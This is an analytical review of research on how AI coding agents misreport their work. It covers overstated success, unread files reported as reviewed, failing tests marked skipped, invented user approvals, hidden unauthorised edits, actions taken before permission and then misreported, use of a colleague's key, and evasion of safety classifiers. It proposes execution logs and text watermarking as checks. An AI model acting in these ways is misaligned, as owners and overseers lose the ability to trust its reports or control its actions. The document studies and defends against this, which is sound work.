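An execution log can show that B ran the tests and that two failed, but not what C believed when it wrote its report. Showing that C knowingly misreported the results requires other evidence, such as reasoning in which C mentions the failures before telling the owner that there were none.

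### What a short report leaves out

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, studied SWE-chat, a public collection of sessions in which developers used coding agents on their own projects. More than four-fifths of the sessions come from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. In 5,115 sessions, the researchers matched the claims in the agent's final message with the logged tool calls. On average, the final message mentioned 9.4% of the agent's actions.

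That number is so low mainly because reports are short. A typical session had 59 actions, and a typical report made four claims. The researchers matched each claim to at most one action, so a typical report could cover at most about 7% of the log. The median report mentioned about 5% of the actions, which is not far below that maximum. Under this rule, an agent that accurately wrote "I updated the date format in all twelve files" would get credit for one edit and appear to have omitted eleven.

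Most of these omissions are harmless, since few owners want a list of thirty file searches. Owners do need to know about a failed test, a skipped check, or a forced push, which can overwrite other people's work. About 0.3% of all logged actions matched patterns for irreversible commands like forced pushes, but each of these counts the same as a file search in the omission rate. The omission rate was also only 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code, so it does little to help spot bad work.

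Reports can also leave out who acted. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich quote claims such as "Committed merge resolution" and "Pushed changes to remote", which have no subject. A reader will assume that the agent means itself. An agent that inherits half of its work and reports in this style can mislead the owner about who did what, even if everything it reports happened.

Some of the claims had no basis in the log. One agent reported that all tests passed, but it had searched the text of the test files without running them. Another reported pushing changes when it had only checked which files had changed. A third wrote "Created PR #117", referring to a pull request (a proposal to merge changes into a project), but its log contained only commands for inspecting an automated build and some related files.

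The third claim could be an overclaim or a false claim. The agent may have invented the pull request, or it may have taken credit for one that the developer or an earlier run had created. The researchers recorded only that the action was missing from the session's log, so we can't tell from their data which happened.

The study also gives no reliable rate of false claims. A language model judged many of the claims, but when the researchers checked 99 of its verdicts by hand, the model had accepted 67% of those claims and the human coder only 36%. The researchers therefore drew no conclusions from the model's verdicts.

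Another of their results is closer to the research on human memory. They reduced each agent's stated plan, log and report to sequences of six types of action, such as reading, writing and running commands. They then measured how much of the report's sequence appeared, in the same order, in the plan and in the log:

repair = (share of the report found in the plan) − (share of the report found in the log)

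A positive value means that the report resembles the plan more than the work. The median across 2,327 sessions was zero, but the value rose as agents departed further from their plans, with a correlation of 0.55. Reports tended to match the log when agents followed their plans, but looked more like the plan when agents abandoned it.

An agent's transcript contains its plans as well as its actions, and an agent that writes its report from the plan could present an intended test run as a completed one. People make a similar mistake when they remember intending to lock the door and conclude that they locked it. The evidence that agents make this mistake is only suggestive, because the measure counts a test run and almost any other command as the same type of action, and a sequence of four claims is very short. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also point out that agents may use the plan as an outline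 for their summaries.

### Claims that go beyond the work

*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) is a better source for a rate of false and unsupported claims. The researchers took 435 reports from randomly chosen SWE-chat sessions. One author compared each report with the conversation and tool records before it, and another checked the result. They counted a claim as unfaithful if the records contradicted it or if it clearly went beyond what the records established. The absence of a test did not by itself make a claim unfaithful.

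By this standard, 162 of the reports (37.24%) contained at least one unfaithful claim. The reports contained about six checkable claims each, so a report could count as one of the 162 even if all but one of its claims were accurate.

To find out what agents get wrong, Yang and colleagues used a separate set of 339 claims. In each case a user had challenged the claim and the agent had then admitted that it was inaccurate or unsupported. Some claims fall into more than one category:

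| Kind of problem | Share of the 339 claims |
|---|---|
| Overstated success, such as calling unfinished work complete | 69.3% |
| Misreported actions, quantities or check results | 13.3% |
| Unsupported or incorrect technical explanations | 12.4% |
| Work or evidence credited to the wrong source, object or version | 8.3% |

Only 13 claims, or 3.8%, misstated whether or when an action had happened or what it had changed. Agents in this set therefore exaggerated the results of real work far more often than they invented work. The true share of invented actions may be higher, since users are more likely to notice a broken feature than a reported check that never took place.

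One agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result and reported "Done". It had pushed to the wrong repository, so the pull request the user cared about had not changed. Another agent pushed a fix and reported that the live service was "deployed and healthy". The service was healthy, but it was still running the older version. The agent had attributed the older version's health to the new one, so it mistook the source of a real result, but it confused versions of the software rather than agents.

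It can be hard to tell whether an agent misread a result or knowingly misreported it. One agent ran a tool that checks code for errors and filtered the output so that it saw little more than a line with the number of files checked. It reported "All clean", but a later check found an error. The agent may have thought the line meant there were no errors, but it had also chosen the filter that hid the rest of the output. The records don't show whether it expected to find errors.

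Agents' admissions of mistakes helped Yang and colleagues find disputed claims, which they then compared with the records. But an admission doesn't reveal why the agent made the mistake. The agent may invent a reason, just as models give reasons for choices they never made.

Three of the 339 claims were wrong about where information came from. In one, an agent attributed part of a web page to the wrong component of the program. The researchers have no category for crediting an action to the wrong agent, so they would have put any such errors in another category.

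### Reviews of files that nobody opened

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, created a test of overclaiming called OverclaimBench. In each of its five tasks, an agent reviews a collection of files, for example to audit a billing service for security problems, vet mathematical proofs, or decide whether a payments service is ready for release. The prompts asked agents to report how they had scoped their review and didn't pressure them to hide anything.

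The researchers tested twelve models, most of them in their developers' own command-line tools, with 20 runs per task. They counted a file as opened if at least one line found only in that file appeared in a tool result, so an agent could pass by seeing one such line from each file. All the files for a task fit into every model's input, so no agent had to skip any for lack of space.

In 67.9% of the 1,140 runs, the agent failed to open every file. Claude Opus 4.8 then judged what the agent had told the user, based on the report and a list of the files that the agent had and had not opened. The table gives results for six of the models:

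| Model | Opened every file | Incomplete reviews: admitted the gap | Incomplete reviews: didn't mention the gap | Incomplete reviews: claimed to be complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 39% | 41% | 0% | 59% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47% | 25% | 2% | 74% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41% | 5% | 37% | 58% |
| Grok-4.6 | 18% | 24% | 66% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0% | 15% | 30% | 55% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 43% | 18% | 9% | 74% |
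| All twelve models | 32% | 20% | 28% | 53% |

Gemini refused three of the tasks, so its figures come from 40 runs instead of 100.

Agents misled the user in 80.4% of the incomplete reviews, either by claiming to have read everything or by not mentioning that they hadn't. Grok-4.6 seldom made an explicit false claim but usually didn't disclose that its review was incomplete, so a test that checked only for false statements would have made it seem far more honest than it was.

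Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the defects that Smyth and colleagues had planted in the files, compared with 32.4% for agents that had opened every file. Agents that admitted a gap missed even more, 76.8%, but their users at least knew that the review was incomplete.

These rates probably overstate how often agents mislead users in everyday work. The researchers made the tasks demanding because agents did not reliably overclaim when given smaller, simpler collections of files.

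Agents that had read less than a tenth of the material claimed a complete review about as often as those that had read nearly all of it. Innocently losing track of which files they had opened can't explain this pattern, because it should make false claims most common when an agent has missed only a file or two.

The agents may not have known that their claims were false. Smyth and colleagues made no inference about intent, and they avoided questioning the agents afterwards because this might have made the models suspect a test. It would still help to ask an agent "Which files did you not open?" just after it claimed a complete review. A correct list would show that the agent had the right information available, while if it couldn't list the files, it would more likely have lost track.

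Smyth and colleagues suggest that training may reward the appearance of finished work. They note that OpenAI traced false claims by its older model o3 to graders that rewarded successful-looking attempts. A model trained this way might write "I reviewed every file" because successful reports contain such sentences, without checking whether it is true. The model would then be inventing an action, rather than confusing sources or lying in the ordinary sense.

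In a further experiment, six Claude and GPT models did the same tasks in 1,200 additional runs, half of which required them to use sub-agents and half of which forbade it. Delegation led to more complete reviews, but when a delegated review was incomplete, the report was misleading in 83% to 100% of cases, depending on the model. For the Claude models, this was significantly more often than when they worked alone.

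OverclaimBench counted a file as opened if either the lead agent or a sub-agent had read it. This is sensible for judging whether the review was complete, but it can't detect a lead agent that takes credit for its sub-agents' reading. If a lead agent wrote "I read all the files" after its sub-agents had read them, the statement counted as true.

Counting in this way also makes the delegation result harder to interpret. An agent that works alone has a record in its transcript of the files it read, but a lead agent may see only what its sub-agents report. If a sub-agent skipped a file and reported a thorough review, the lead agent may have repeated that claim with no sign that it was false.

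The tests included GPT-5.6 and the first Claude 5 models but not the newer GPT-6.2 models or Claude Fable 5.2.

### What users notice

People who use agents describe a wider range of problems. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, searched 163,487 Reddit posts for cases where an agent handled a task in a way the user had not expected. They sorted the complaints into 23 kinds. In four of these, the agent misrepresents its actions, the state of the files and systems it works on, the tools it has, or the sources it cites.

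One agent reported that it had updated all 15 files, but its user discovered that it had left one unchanged. Another told its user that it couldn't send email, although it had a connection to Gmail. A third, asked to make failing tests pass, marked them to be skipped. It could then have truthfully reported that no tests were failing, which would have misled the user. This looks more like knowing misreporting than the other two cases, but a user's description of the outcome isn't enough to establish that the agent knew its report was misleading.

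The number of complaints about a problem is a poor guide to how common it is. Mittal and colleagues showed 73 experienced users descriptions of the 23 kinds of failure and asked which they had encountered. The number of users who had encountered each kind had almost no correlation (0.03) with how often it appeared on Reddit. Participants also rated the more serious failures as harder to notice, so the worst ones may be underreported.

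None of the 23 kinds covers an agent that takes credit for another agent's work. Users would have trouble noticing this. If agent C says it made agent A's edit to dates.py, the edit is there and works, so the owner has no reason to check who made it. A claimed update that was never made is easier to notice, because something eventually breaks.

### Claude's mix-ups over who said what

Some users have noticed the reverse error, in which an agent attributes its own words to the user. In January 2026, the developer Gareth Dwyer asked Claude Code to find the five worst errors in a draft article. Dwyer (2026) recounts in *The worst bug I've seen so far in Claude Code* that Claude found five typos and then wrote, "Those are all intentional actually, leave them as is. Please deploy." It published the uncorrected draft. When Dwyer asked about this, Claude answered, "Ha, no that was your message!"

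In another session, Claude asked whether it should continue a search for cheap flights and then answered for Dwyer that it had done enough.

Young describes on the forum LessWrong how Claude Code did something similar while monitoring the training of other models. Claude wrote messages that began with "Human:", some with instructions to monitor differently, and then followed those instructions. Young saw this with Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

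A reader of Young's post added a transcript from Claude Opus 4.6. Claude had asked whether to commit its changes (save them to the project's history). A notice arrived that a background agent had finished, followed by the text "Yes, please commit." When the user objected that they had never typed this, Claude agreed that the message had only appeared to come from them. It promised to disregard the message but didn't recognise it as its own.

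These are false disavowals, because Claude wrote the text and attributed it to someone else. They can do more harm than an inaccurate report at the end of a task, because the agent can treat the invented message as permission to act.

In *Claude mixes up who said what* (April 2026), Dwyer blamed the mix-ups on the software around the model, which he thought was labelling Claude's internal reasoning as user messages. He later added that other people doubted this because they had seen similar mix-ups in other products, including ChatGPT. The mix-ups also seemed to happen more often as conversations approached the maximum length.

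In each case, the text that the software sent to the model would show whether the software or Claude made the error. If the invented approval was labeled as a user message, the software was at fault, and Claude's reply to Dwyer was an accurate reading of a mislabeled transcript. If it had the assistant label, Claude misread the transcript. Screenshots of a conversation don't necessarily show which label the model received.

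The available clues point more towards the model. In the transcript from Young's reader, the program put an arrow beside the user's real message. It marked the invented approval with the dot it uses for Claude's output and for notices, so it apparently did not treat the approval as typed by the user. The invented messages also sound like a user giving instructions rather than a model reasoning. Ye and colleagues found that a text's style can outweigh its role label inside a model, which would explain how Claude could write a message in a user's voice and then obey it.

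Software can still create the conditions for the error. In the transcript from Young's reader, the notice from the background agent arrived just when Claude was waiting for the user's answer. According to Anthropic's release notes for Claude Code, notices about background tasks now state that no human input has occurred, so that Claude doesn't act on "fabricated in-transcript approvals". That wording suggests Anthropic also thinks the approvals originated in the transcript, and that a clearer notice can keep Claude from acting on them.

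In at least one case, both the model and the software were at fault. A user of the code editor Cursor, running Opus 4.7, found messages in a conversation that they had never sent, including "I choose B" in Chinese. In the forum thread *Agent appears to inject fake user_query / Human transcript*, Cursor's staff confirmed two faults. Cursor sometimes told the model to continue an interrupted answer when the answer was already complete. The model also repeated the markers that surround a user's message in its prompt, and because Cursor did not neutralise them, the repeated text could look like a real message.

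Misreading a result fits these cases least well of the four explanations. Claude invented something the user might have said when it wrote the approval, and if the label was correct, it confused sources when it later insisted that Dwyer had said it. One of Young's readers worried that a model could learn to invent permission for a shortcut it wanted to take. These cases don't rule this out, but the invented flight message ended a task rather than permitting anything risky, and nobody has published reasoning in which Claude planned such a message.

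Anthropic has confirmed that a separate fault in Claude Code kept removing Claude's earlier reasoning from the conversation, so Claude carried on working "increasingly without memory of why" it had chosen its actions. Users noticed that it was forgetful, repeated itself and made odd choices of tools. Anyone who had studied only Claude's behaviour might have blamed the model rather than the software.

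### Claims that pass from agent to agent

In the AI Village, where agents work together, false claims in one agent's messages have reappeared in other agents' reports. An agent that repeats another's claim has not necessarily confused the other's actions with its own. Suppose agent B falsely tells the group that it has emailed the participants. If agent A then reports "B says it has emailed the participants", A has repeated a false claim but correctly named its source. If A writes "We have emailed the participants", the agents' owner can't see that the claim comes only from B. If A writes "I have emailed the participants", it has also confused B's supposed action with its own.

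The chat keeps every message with its sender, so an investigator can trace a claim to the agent that first made it, then check the action logs to see whether the claimed action took place. Neither record shows why the first agent made the claim.

Claude Sonnet 4.5's denial that it had revealed its role in the Village's saboteur game illustrates this limit. It may have confused its private memory with the public chat, since both contained text it had written. But the game rewarded saboteurs for staying hidden, so it also had a reason to lie. The timestamped messages prove that the denial was false, but they can't show whether it was an honest mistake or a lie.

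A lead agent can also report a sub-agent's claim with more certainty than the sub-agent expressed. In one case Yang and colleagues analysed, a program played no sound, and a sub-agent suggested that one audio component might not be receiving a signal. In its final report, the lead agent stated as a fact that the component's output "doesn't carry audio data". No test had isolated that component as the cause, and someone who read only the final report would not know that the claim started as a sub-agent's guess.

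Anthropic also acknowledges, in its system card for Claude Opus 5 as quoted by Smyth and colleagues, that the model "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them".

None of the three studies that compared agents' reports with records of their actions separately counted claims about other agents' actions. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich included launching sub-agents as a type of action but did not examine how agents reported the sub-agents' work. Smyth and colleagues combined the work of lead agents and sub-agents, and Yang and colleagues left reports between agents to future research. The studies therefore don't show how many of the unfaithful claims were about real actions by someone else.

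Researchers could use agents' reports and session logs to find out how well deployed agents tell their own actions from those of others. For each action claimed in a report, they would have to record which agent took it according to the report and which agent took it according to the log. Sessions with sub-agents would be a good place to start because they already contain actions by more than one agent.

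### What developers report about their newest models

Developers have also measured how honestly their newer models report on their work. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026), OpenAI reports that the two models took fewer improper actions than GPT-6 Astra in simulated workplace tasks. But in two of the company's tests, they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Additional instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions.

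Reminding the models to mention obstacles improved their reports, which suggests that in many cases they had registered that a file was missing but left this out unless prompted. If they hadn't registered it, the reminder should have helped little. The improvement doesn't show whether they left it out to look more successful or because it didn't seem worth mentioning.

Overall alignment scores are less informative about how honestly agents report their actions. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks, OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra triggered about half as many warnings of serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. Those warnings can cover any kind of misbehaviour, so honest reporting could have improved by more than the overall results suggest, or not at all.

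Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 is less likely than earlier models to falsely claim that it has completed a task. In fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it monitored, the company also found the model getting around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. A model might overstate a user's permission because it has confused its own text with the user's, as Claude did with Dwyer, or to get past the check. The rate alone doesn't distinguish between these two explanations.

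Results for a single model can also differ greatly between tests. According to Digital Applied (2026), which analysed Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Fable 5 summarised code work dishonestly 4.6% of the time, compared with 65.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. But in OverclaimBench, which tested whether models admitted to skipping part of a long and tedious job, Fable 5 misled the user in 40 of its 53 incomplete reviews. A low rate of dishonest code summaries is therefore not enough reason to trust a model to admit that it skipped work.

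## Records and checks that do not depend on the agent's memory

An execution log can show who did what even when the agents can't tell. The software has to record the details of each action as it happens, because nobody can reliably recover them later from the transcript.

### An execution log for dates.py

The first entry records agent A's edit to dates.py. The software knows which run sent the command, so it can enter the run, the agent and the agent's role without asking the model. It adds the model that produced the command, the command itself, the tool's response and the time. It also records who authorised the edit, which here was the owner, whose bug report arrived at 10:00. B's test run adds a second entry, and C's later correction to another file, calendar.py, adds a third:

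| Entry | Time | Run | Agent | Model | Tool call | Result | Authorised by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10:04 | 1 | A, developer | X | Edit dates.py | File saved | Owner's bug report, 10:00 |
| 2 | 10:09 | 2 | B, tester | Y | Run all tests | 38 passed, 2 failed | Tester's standing instructions |
| 3 | 10:26 | 3 | C, tester | X | Edit calendar.py | File saved | Owner's message, 10:24 |

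If the owner asks C "What did you do?" at 10:13, just after C has started, the log contains the answer for every reading of "you". Run 3 has no entries yet, model X has edited dates.py, and a tester has run the tests.

Suppose the owner asks again at 10:30, and C replies that it ran the tests, checked the documentation, didn't change calendar.py and has fixed the date bug. The owner checks each claimed action by looking for a matching entry and seeing which run it belongs to. Entry 2 records the tests but belongs to run 2, so C has made a false claim. No entry matches the documentation check, so that is an overclaim. Entry 3 records the change to calendar.py and belongs to C's own run, so C's denial is a false disavowal. The owner can do all this without judging C's memory or honesty, and a simple program could do the matching if agents listed their actions in a fixed format.

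The overclaim is the least certain of the three findings, because a missing entry is evidence only if the action would have produced one. If the documentation was already in the transcript that C inherited, C could have read it without calling a tool.

C's statement that the bug is fixed concerns an outcome, and the log can't confirm or refute it. Two tests failed at 10:09, and nobody has run the tests since C's correction at 10:26, so the statement is unsupported, though it could still be true. Running the tests again would help, but all forty could pass without any of them covering the reported bug. A better check is one the owner chose before the work began, such as whether the program correctly reads 29 February 2028.

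The log also can't show whose idea the fix was. A made the edit, but the owner may have suggested it in the bug report. The full transcript would show where the idea first appeared in writing. Wu and colleagues could trace agents' supposed "initial thoughts" to advice planted in a user's message this way. Even if the idea first appears in the bug report, A may have reached it independently.

### How a log can mislead

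Logs often record the account instead of the agent. If A, B and C all save their changes through one account called "build-bot", the project's history lists build-bot as the author of both edits, and nobody can use it to check C's denial about calendar.py. The timestamps might still show which agent made each edit if the agents work one after another, but not if they work in parallel. Each entry therefore needs the number of the run, and a sub-agent's entry also needs the number of the run that started it.

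Copied history can have the same effect. When C takes over, the software may load A's and B's tool calls into C's transcript and, if carelessly designed, could log them again as calls by run 3. The log would then appear to confirm C's false claim that it ran the tests.

Developers may also want to replace old entries in a long log with a summary, but the summary can omit the agents' names, as a summarised transcript can. The software should therefore keep the original entries and include their numbers in the summary.

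The least reliable arrangement is a log that the model writes itself. An entry such as "10:28, ran all tests, all passed" is a self-report with a timestamp, and it can contain any error that an ordinary self-report can. A log written by software is little better if agents can alter it. Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram (2026) recount in *The Agent Knew* that earlier versions of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview hid unauthorised edits from the change history.

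Their own experiments show why a log also needs the time of each approval. They gave agents simulated office tasks in which a single fact, such as a line in a policy, decided whether an action was allowed. In one task, an agent running on Google's Gemma 4 had to cut a cloud computing bill. It shut down two groups of servers without permission, then requested and received it. Its report listed the approvals, with their ticket numbers, ahead of the shutdowns. Everything the report listed did happen, and only the order of events shows that the agent had no permission when it acted.

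In the same task, an agent running on the open model Muse-Glimmer-30B shut down servers that another team had reserved. It then asked that team for permission as though the servers were still running, and the team refused. The agent reported that it could not reduce the bill because the shutdown had been denied. The owner of the servers would have had little reason to doubt this false disavowal, since the request and the refusal were both real.

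### Showing the log to the agent

An agent that has forgotten or confused its actions should report them more accurately if the software shows it the log. Fayyazi and colleagues tested this with agents that had taken an action despite seeing a fact that ruled it out. They restarted each agent several times from the point just before it wrote its report, changing only the last message it received.

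In the baseline, the message only asked for a final report. One alternative also told the agent to check the report against the actions it had executed. This general reminder increased false reports, although the researchers don't say by how much. Another alternative supplied a software-generated log that listed, in order, each action that had changed something and its result. With the log, false reports fell from 80% to 71% among agents that had asked for permission only after acting.

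That is a small improvement, given that the message contained the correct answer. Fayyazi and colleagues conclude that the agents misreported knowingly, because the facts were in their transcripts. Some agents' reasoning supports this. One agent running on Muse had used a colleague's personal key to install a software update. Before writing its report, it noted, "The deployment already happened with unauthorized key", but it then told the user that the deployment could not go ahead.

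The result is less relevant to agents that confuse their actions with those of others, because each of these agents worked alone and the log could not correct a mistake about who had acted. If C mistakes B's test run for its own, a log that names B gives C information it had overlooked, so the log might help much more. Nobody appears to have tested this.

Fayyazi and colleagues also tried a template with four fields: what the agent did and did not accomplish, the tool results that support each statement, any limitations, and the next step. The table shows the share of false reports with the plain request and with the template:

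| Model | Asked permission after acting: plain request | Asked permission after acting: template | Other violations: plain request | Other violations: template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muse-Glimmer-30B | 76% | 30% | 78% | 24% |
| Gemma 4 | 84% | 63% | 7% | 6% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 68% | 73% | 13% | 40% |

The template greatly helped Muse but made gpt-oss-20b worse. In one case, gpt-oss-20b had used a colleague's personal access token to export sales figures. When asked for a plain report, it didn't mention whose token it was. With the template, it correctly cited the tool's output as evidence, but to fill in the limitations field, it falsely stated that no step had encountered a policy violation.

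A judge model labelled the reports by comparing them with the log. In a blind check of the labels, about nine in ten of the reports it called false were false, but it missed some other false reports, so the true rates may be higher. All the models tested were open and had about 20 to 30 billion parameters. Before using such a template, a team should test it on its own model.

### Marking each agent's text

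If somebody copies an agent's text into an email or a document without the log, readers can't use the log to check which agent wrote it. *When Only the Final Text Survives* (Nian, Cao and colleagues, 2026) proposes putting the evidence of authorship in the text itself. Its method, Implicit Execution Tracing, slightly biases each agent's choice of words according to a secret key.

Just before the model chooses a token, the software shuffles the list of possible tokens in an order that depends on the agent's key and the preceding token. It then makes the tokens in some positions slightly more likely and others slightly less, in a fixed pattern that also depends on the key. Finally, it restores the original order, and the model draws the next token as usual. Readers don't notice the change because the favoured tokens are different at each step.

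An auditor who holds all the keys can repeat the shuffling and score each token under each agent's pattern. The score of agent a for the stretch of text that begins at token t is the average over the next w tokens:

f(t, a) = (1/w) × (sum of the scores of tokens t to t + w − 1 under a's key)

When a passage is scored with the key of an agent that didn't write it, high and low scores roughly cancel out, so the average is close to zero. The writer's key gives an average reliably above zero. The auditor assigns the passage to the agent whose key gives the highest average, and identifies boundaries between agents by finding where the highest-scoring key changes.

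Nian and colleagues tested this with teams of four to six agents, all running on Llama-3.1-8B. The method assigned 82% to 87% of tokens to the right agent. GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-V3.1, given only the text and the number of agents, got 19% to 32% right, and guessing would get about 17% to 25%. A statistical method that compared passages with a profile of each agent reached 73% to 77%, so the text contained other clues.

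This could distinguish A's writing from C's, which neither style nor entropy can reliably do when two agents run on the same model. The software would have to issue a new key for each run, not just for each role. The auditor would then have more keys to consider, but in tests with four agents, accuracy fell only from 86.3% to 86.0% when the number of keys rose from four to twelve.

The mark would be much weaker evidence about tool calls than about the conversations used in the experiments. The auditor was most accurate on stretches of 64 tokens, and a test command is far shorter. It is also so predictable that a slight bias will seldom change a token, while models have more freedom to choose their words in conversation.

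Later changes to the text weaken the mark as well. Translation into French and back reduced accuracy by 2.4%, translation into Chinese and back by 5.3%, and replacing a tenth of the passages with unmarked text by 5.6%. Heavier rewriting weakens the mark more. The method also depends on every agent's developer adding the marks. Nian and colleagues did not study forgery, but anyone who obtained A's key could write text that an auditor would attribute to A.

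Even a perfect mark identifies only who worded a passage, and a different agent may have performed the action it describes. If C paraphrases B's test report in the first person, the sentence "I ran the tests" will carry C's mark but be false. If C copies one of A's sentences word for word, the copy will keep A's mark, even though C put it in the report.

### Asking another model which agent was at fault

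When a team of agents fails at a task, developers often ask an outside model which agent caused the failure and at which step. The record already shows who performed each action, so this question, unlike the owner's question to C, is usually about which action was the mistake.

In the dates.py example, the log records that A edited the file and B ran the tests, two of which failed. That isn't enough to tell whether A's edit caused the failures, because the two tests might have been failing before A started. A model can make an informed guess by reading the code, but running the same tests on the version of dates.py from before the edit would settle it.

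Researchers commonly measure this ability on Who&When, a collection of 184 failed runs in which experts marked the responsible agent and the decisive step. The best method in the original 2025 study named the right agent in 53.5% of cases and the right step in 14.2%, according to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), and some methods did worse than random guessing. The gap between the two scores is often large. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) reports that on the failures of hand-built teams, GPT-4o named the right agent 59.8% of the time but the right step only 6.9%, often blaming the right agent for the wrong reason.

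A newer general model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, did only somewhat better. *ASCon* reports that it found the right agent in 58.7% of the Who&When cases and the right step in 22.3%. With hints from the paper's small specialised model, its scores rose to 67.4% and 43.5%. The specialised model alone scored 81.0% and 63.3% on failures similar to those in its training data, but only 45.7% and 20.1% on Who&When. A high score on one set of failures therefore doesn't mean that a tool will work on another team's agents. None of these figures comes from today's strongest models.

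Some of the difficulty lies in the benchmarks, because one that accepts a single answer will count some defensible verdicts as wrong. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, Kim and colleagues (2026) had three experts independently mark every step that contributed to failure in 289 runs. Of the steps that at least one expert marked, 16.2% were marked by all three and 56.1% by only one. The experts differed partly because they expected different strategies. One might blame an agent for writing code before searching the web, while another might consider that a reasonable way to start.

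Instead, In and colleagues scored how well models ranked steps by how many experts had marked them, with 1 for a perfect ranking. On the longer runs of hand-built teams, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.44, compared with 0.13 for random ranking. On shorter runs of automatically designed teams, the scores were 0.79 and 0.31. Combining the answers of models from different companies improved the ranking. They conclude that earlier studies underestimated the models, which seems right, but a ranking that scores 0.44 is still far from reliable enough for a team to accept without checking.

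Benchmark scores can also overstate how well a method finds mistakes. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) identifies the position of the step marked as the mistake as the main confound. If mistakes tend to occur at certain points in a run, a method can score well by guessing those points without analyzing the failure. The paper therefore reports how much a method improves on such guesses.

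Outside models also depend on records that identify the agents. When Nian and colleagues removed the agents' names from Who&When transcripts, a small Llama model's accuracy in naming the responsible agent fell to at most 4.2%, from 35% to 54% depending on the method. The drop is largely unavoidable, because a model can't name an agent whose name appears nowhere in the transcript. After the auditor recovered the names from marked text, the model's accuracy rose to between 21.5% and 24.5%.

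Unlike C, an outside judge has no work of its own in the transcript to favour. But if it runs on the same model as A and C, their work will look familiar to it, so it may be wise to choose a different model.

### What self-reports are still good for

A strict owner might accept only statements that an agent ties to a log entry. This would prevent false claims about who acted if software checks whether the entry exists and which run it belongs to. It isn't enough for the agent to supply the evidence itself, since gpt-oss-20b gave a false assurance after a genuine tool result.

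The rule would also exclude much of what makes a report useful. No log entry shows what A was trying to achieve, which alternatives it rejected, or that it was unsure about time zones. A report can also pick out the one action in a long log that the owner needs to know about. In an experiment by Fayyazi and colleagues, an agent running on Muse couldn't edit a locked file, so it wrote a corrected copy elsewhere and copied it over the original. All the tests then passed. In its report, the agent described the workaround, disclosed that it had been denied permission, and asked for a review. The log held the same actions, but a reader would have had to notice two ordinary file commands and realize that together they bypassed the lock.

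The main objection to keeping such accounts is that nobody can check most of them. Models readily give reasons for choices they never made, so C's explanation of A's edit may sound as convincing as A's own. If the reasons matter, it is better to have the agent write down its aim before it acts and have the software store it with a timestamp. The agent then can't have made up the aim afterwards to fit the result, though the stated aim may still not be the real cause of the action. The stored aim is also linked to the run that wrote it, so C can't later present A's aim as its own without contradicting the record.

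Log entries alone can also mislead. If an agent marked failing tests to be skipped, as one Reddit user's agent did, the strict rule would still let it cite a test run with no failures. The owner would learn about the skipped tests only if they read the earlier entries or the agent mentioned them.

The two positions are easier to reconcile if the report has separate parts for different kinds of statement. Software can write the list of actions from the log, naming the agent responsible for each, so that nobody has to rely on C's memory for it. C can then add its aims, doubts and explanations, clearly labelled as its own account. The owner should treat assurances and doubts in that account differently. An assurance that all is well needs independent support, because acting on it can do harm if it is false. The owner also shouldn't take silence about problems as an assurance, since agents in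 OverclaimBench often failed to mention unread files. A stated doubt is worth following up without such support, because checking it usually takes little effort. If C writes that it never tried a date before 1970, the owner can try one in a few seconds, without first working out whether C remembers its work correctly.
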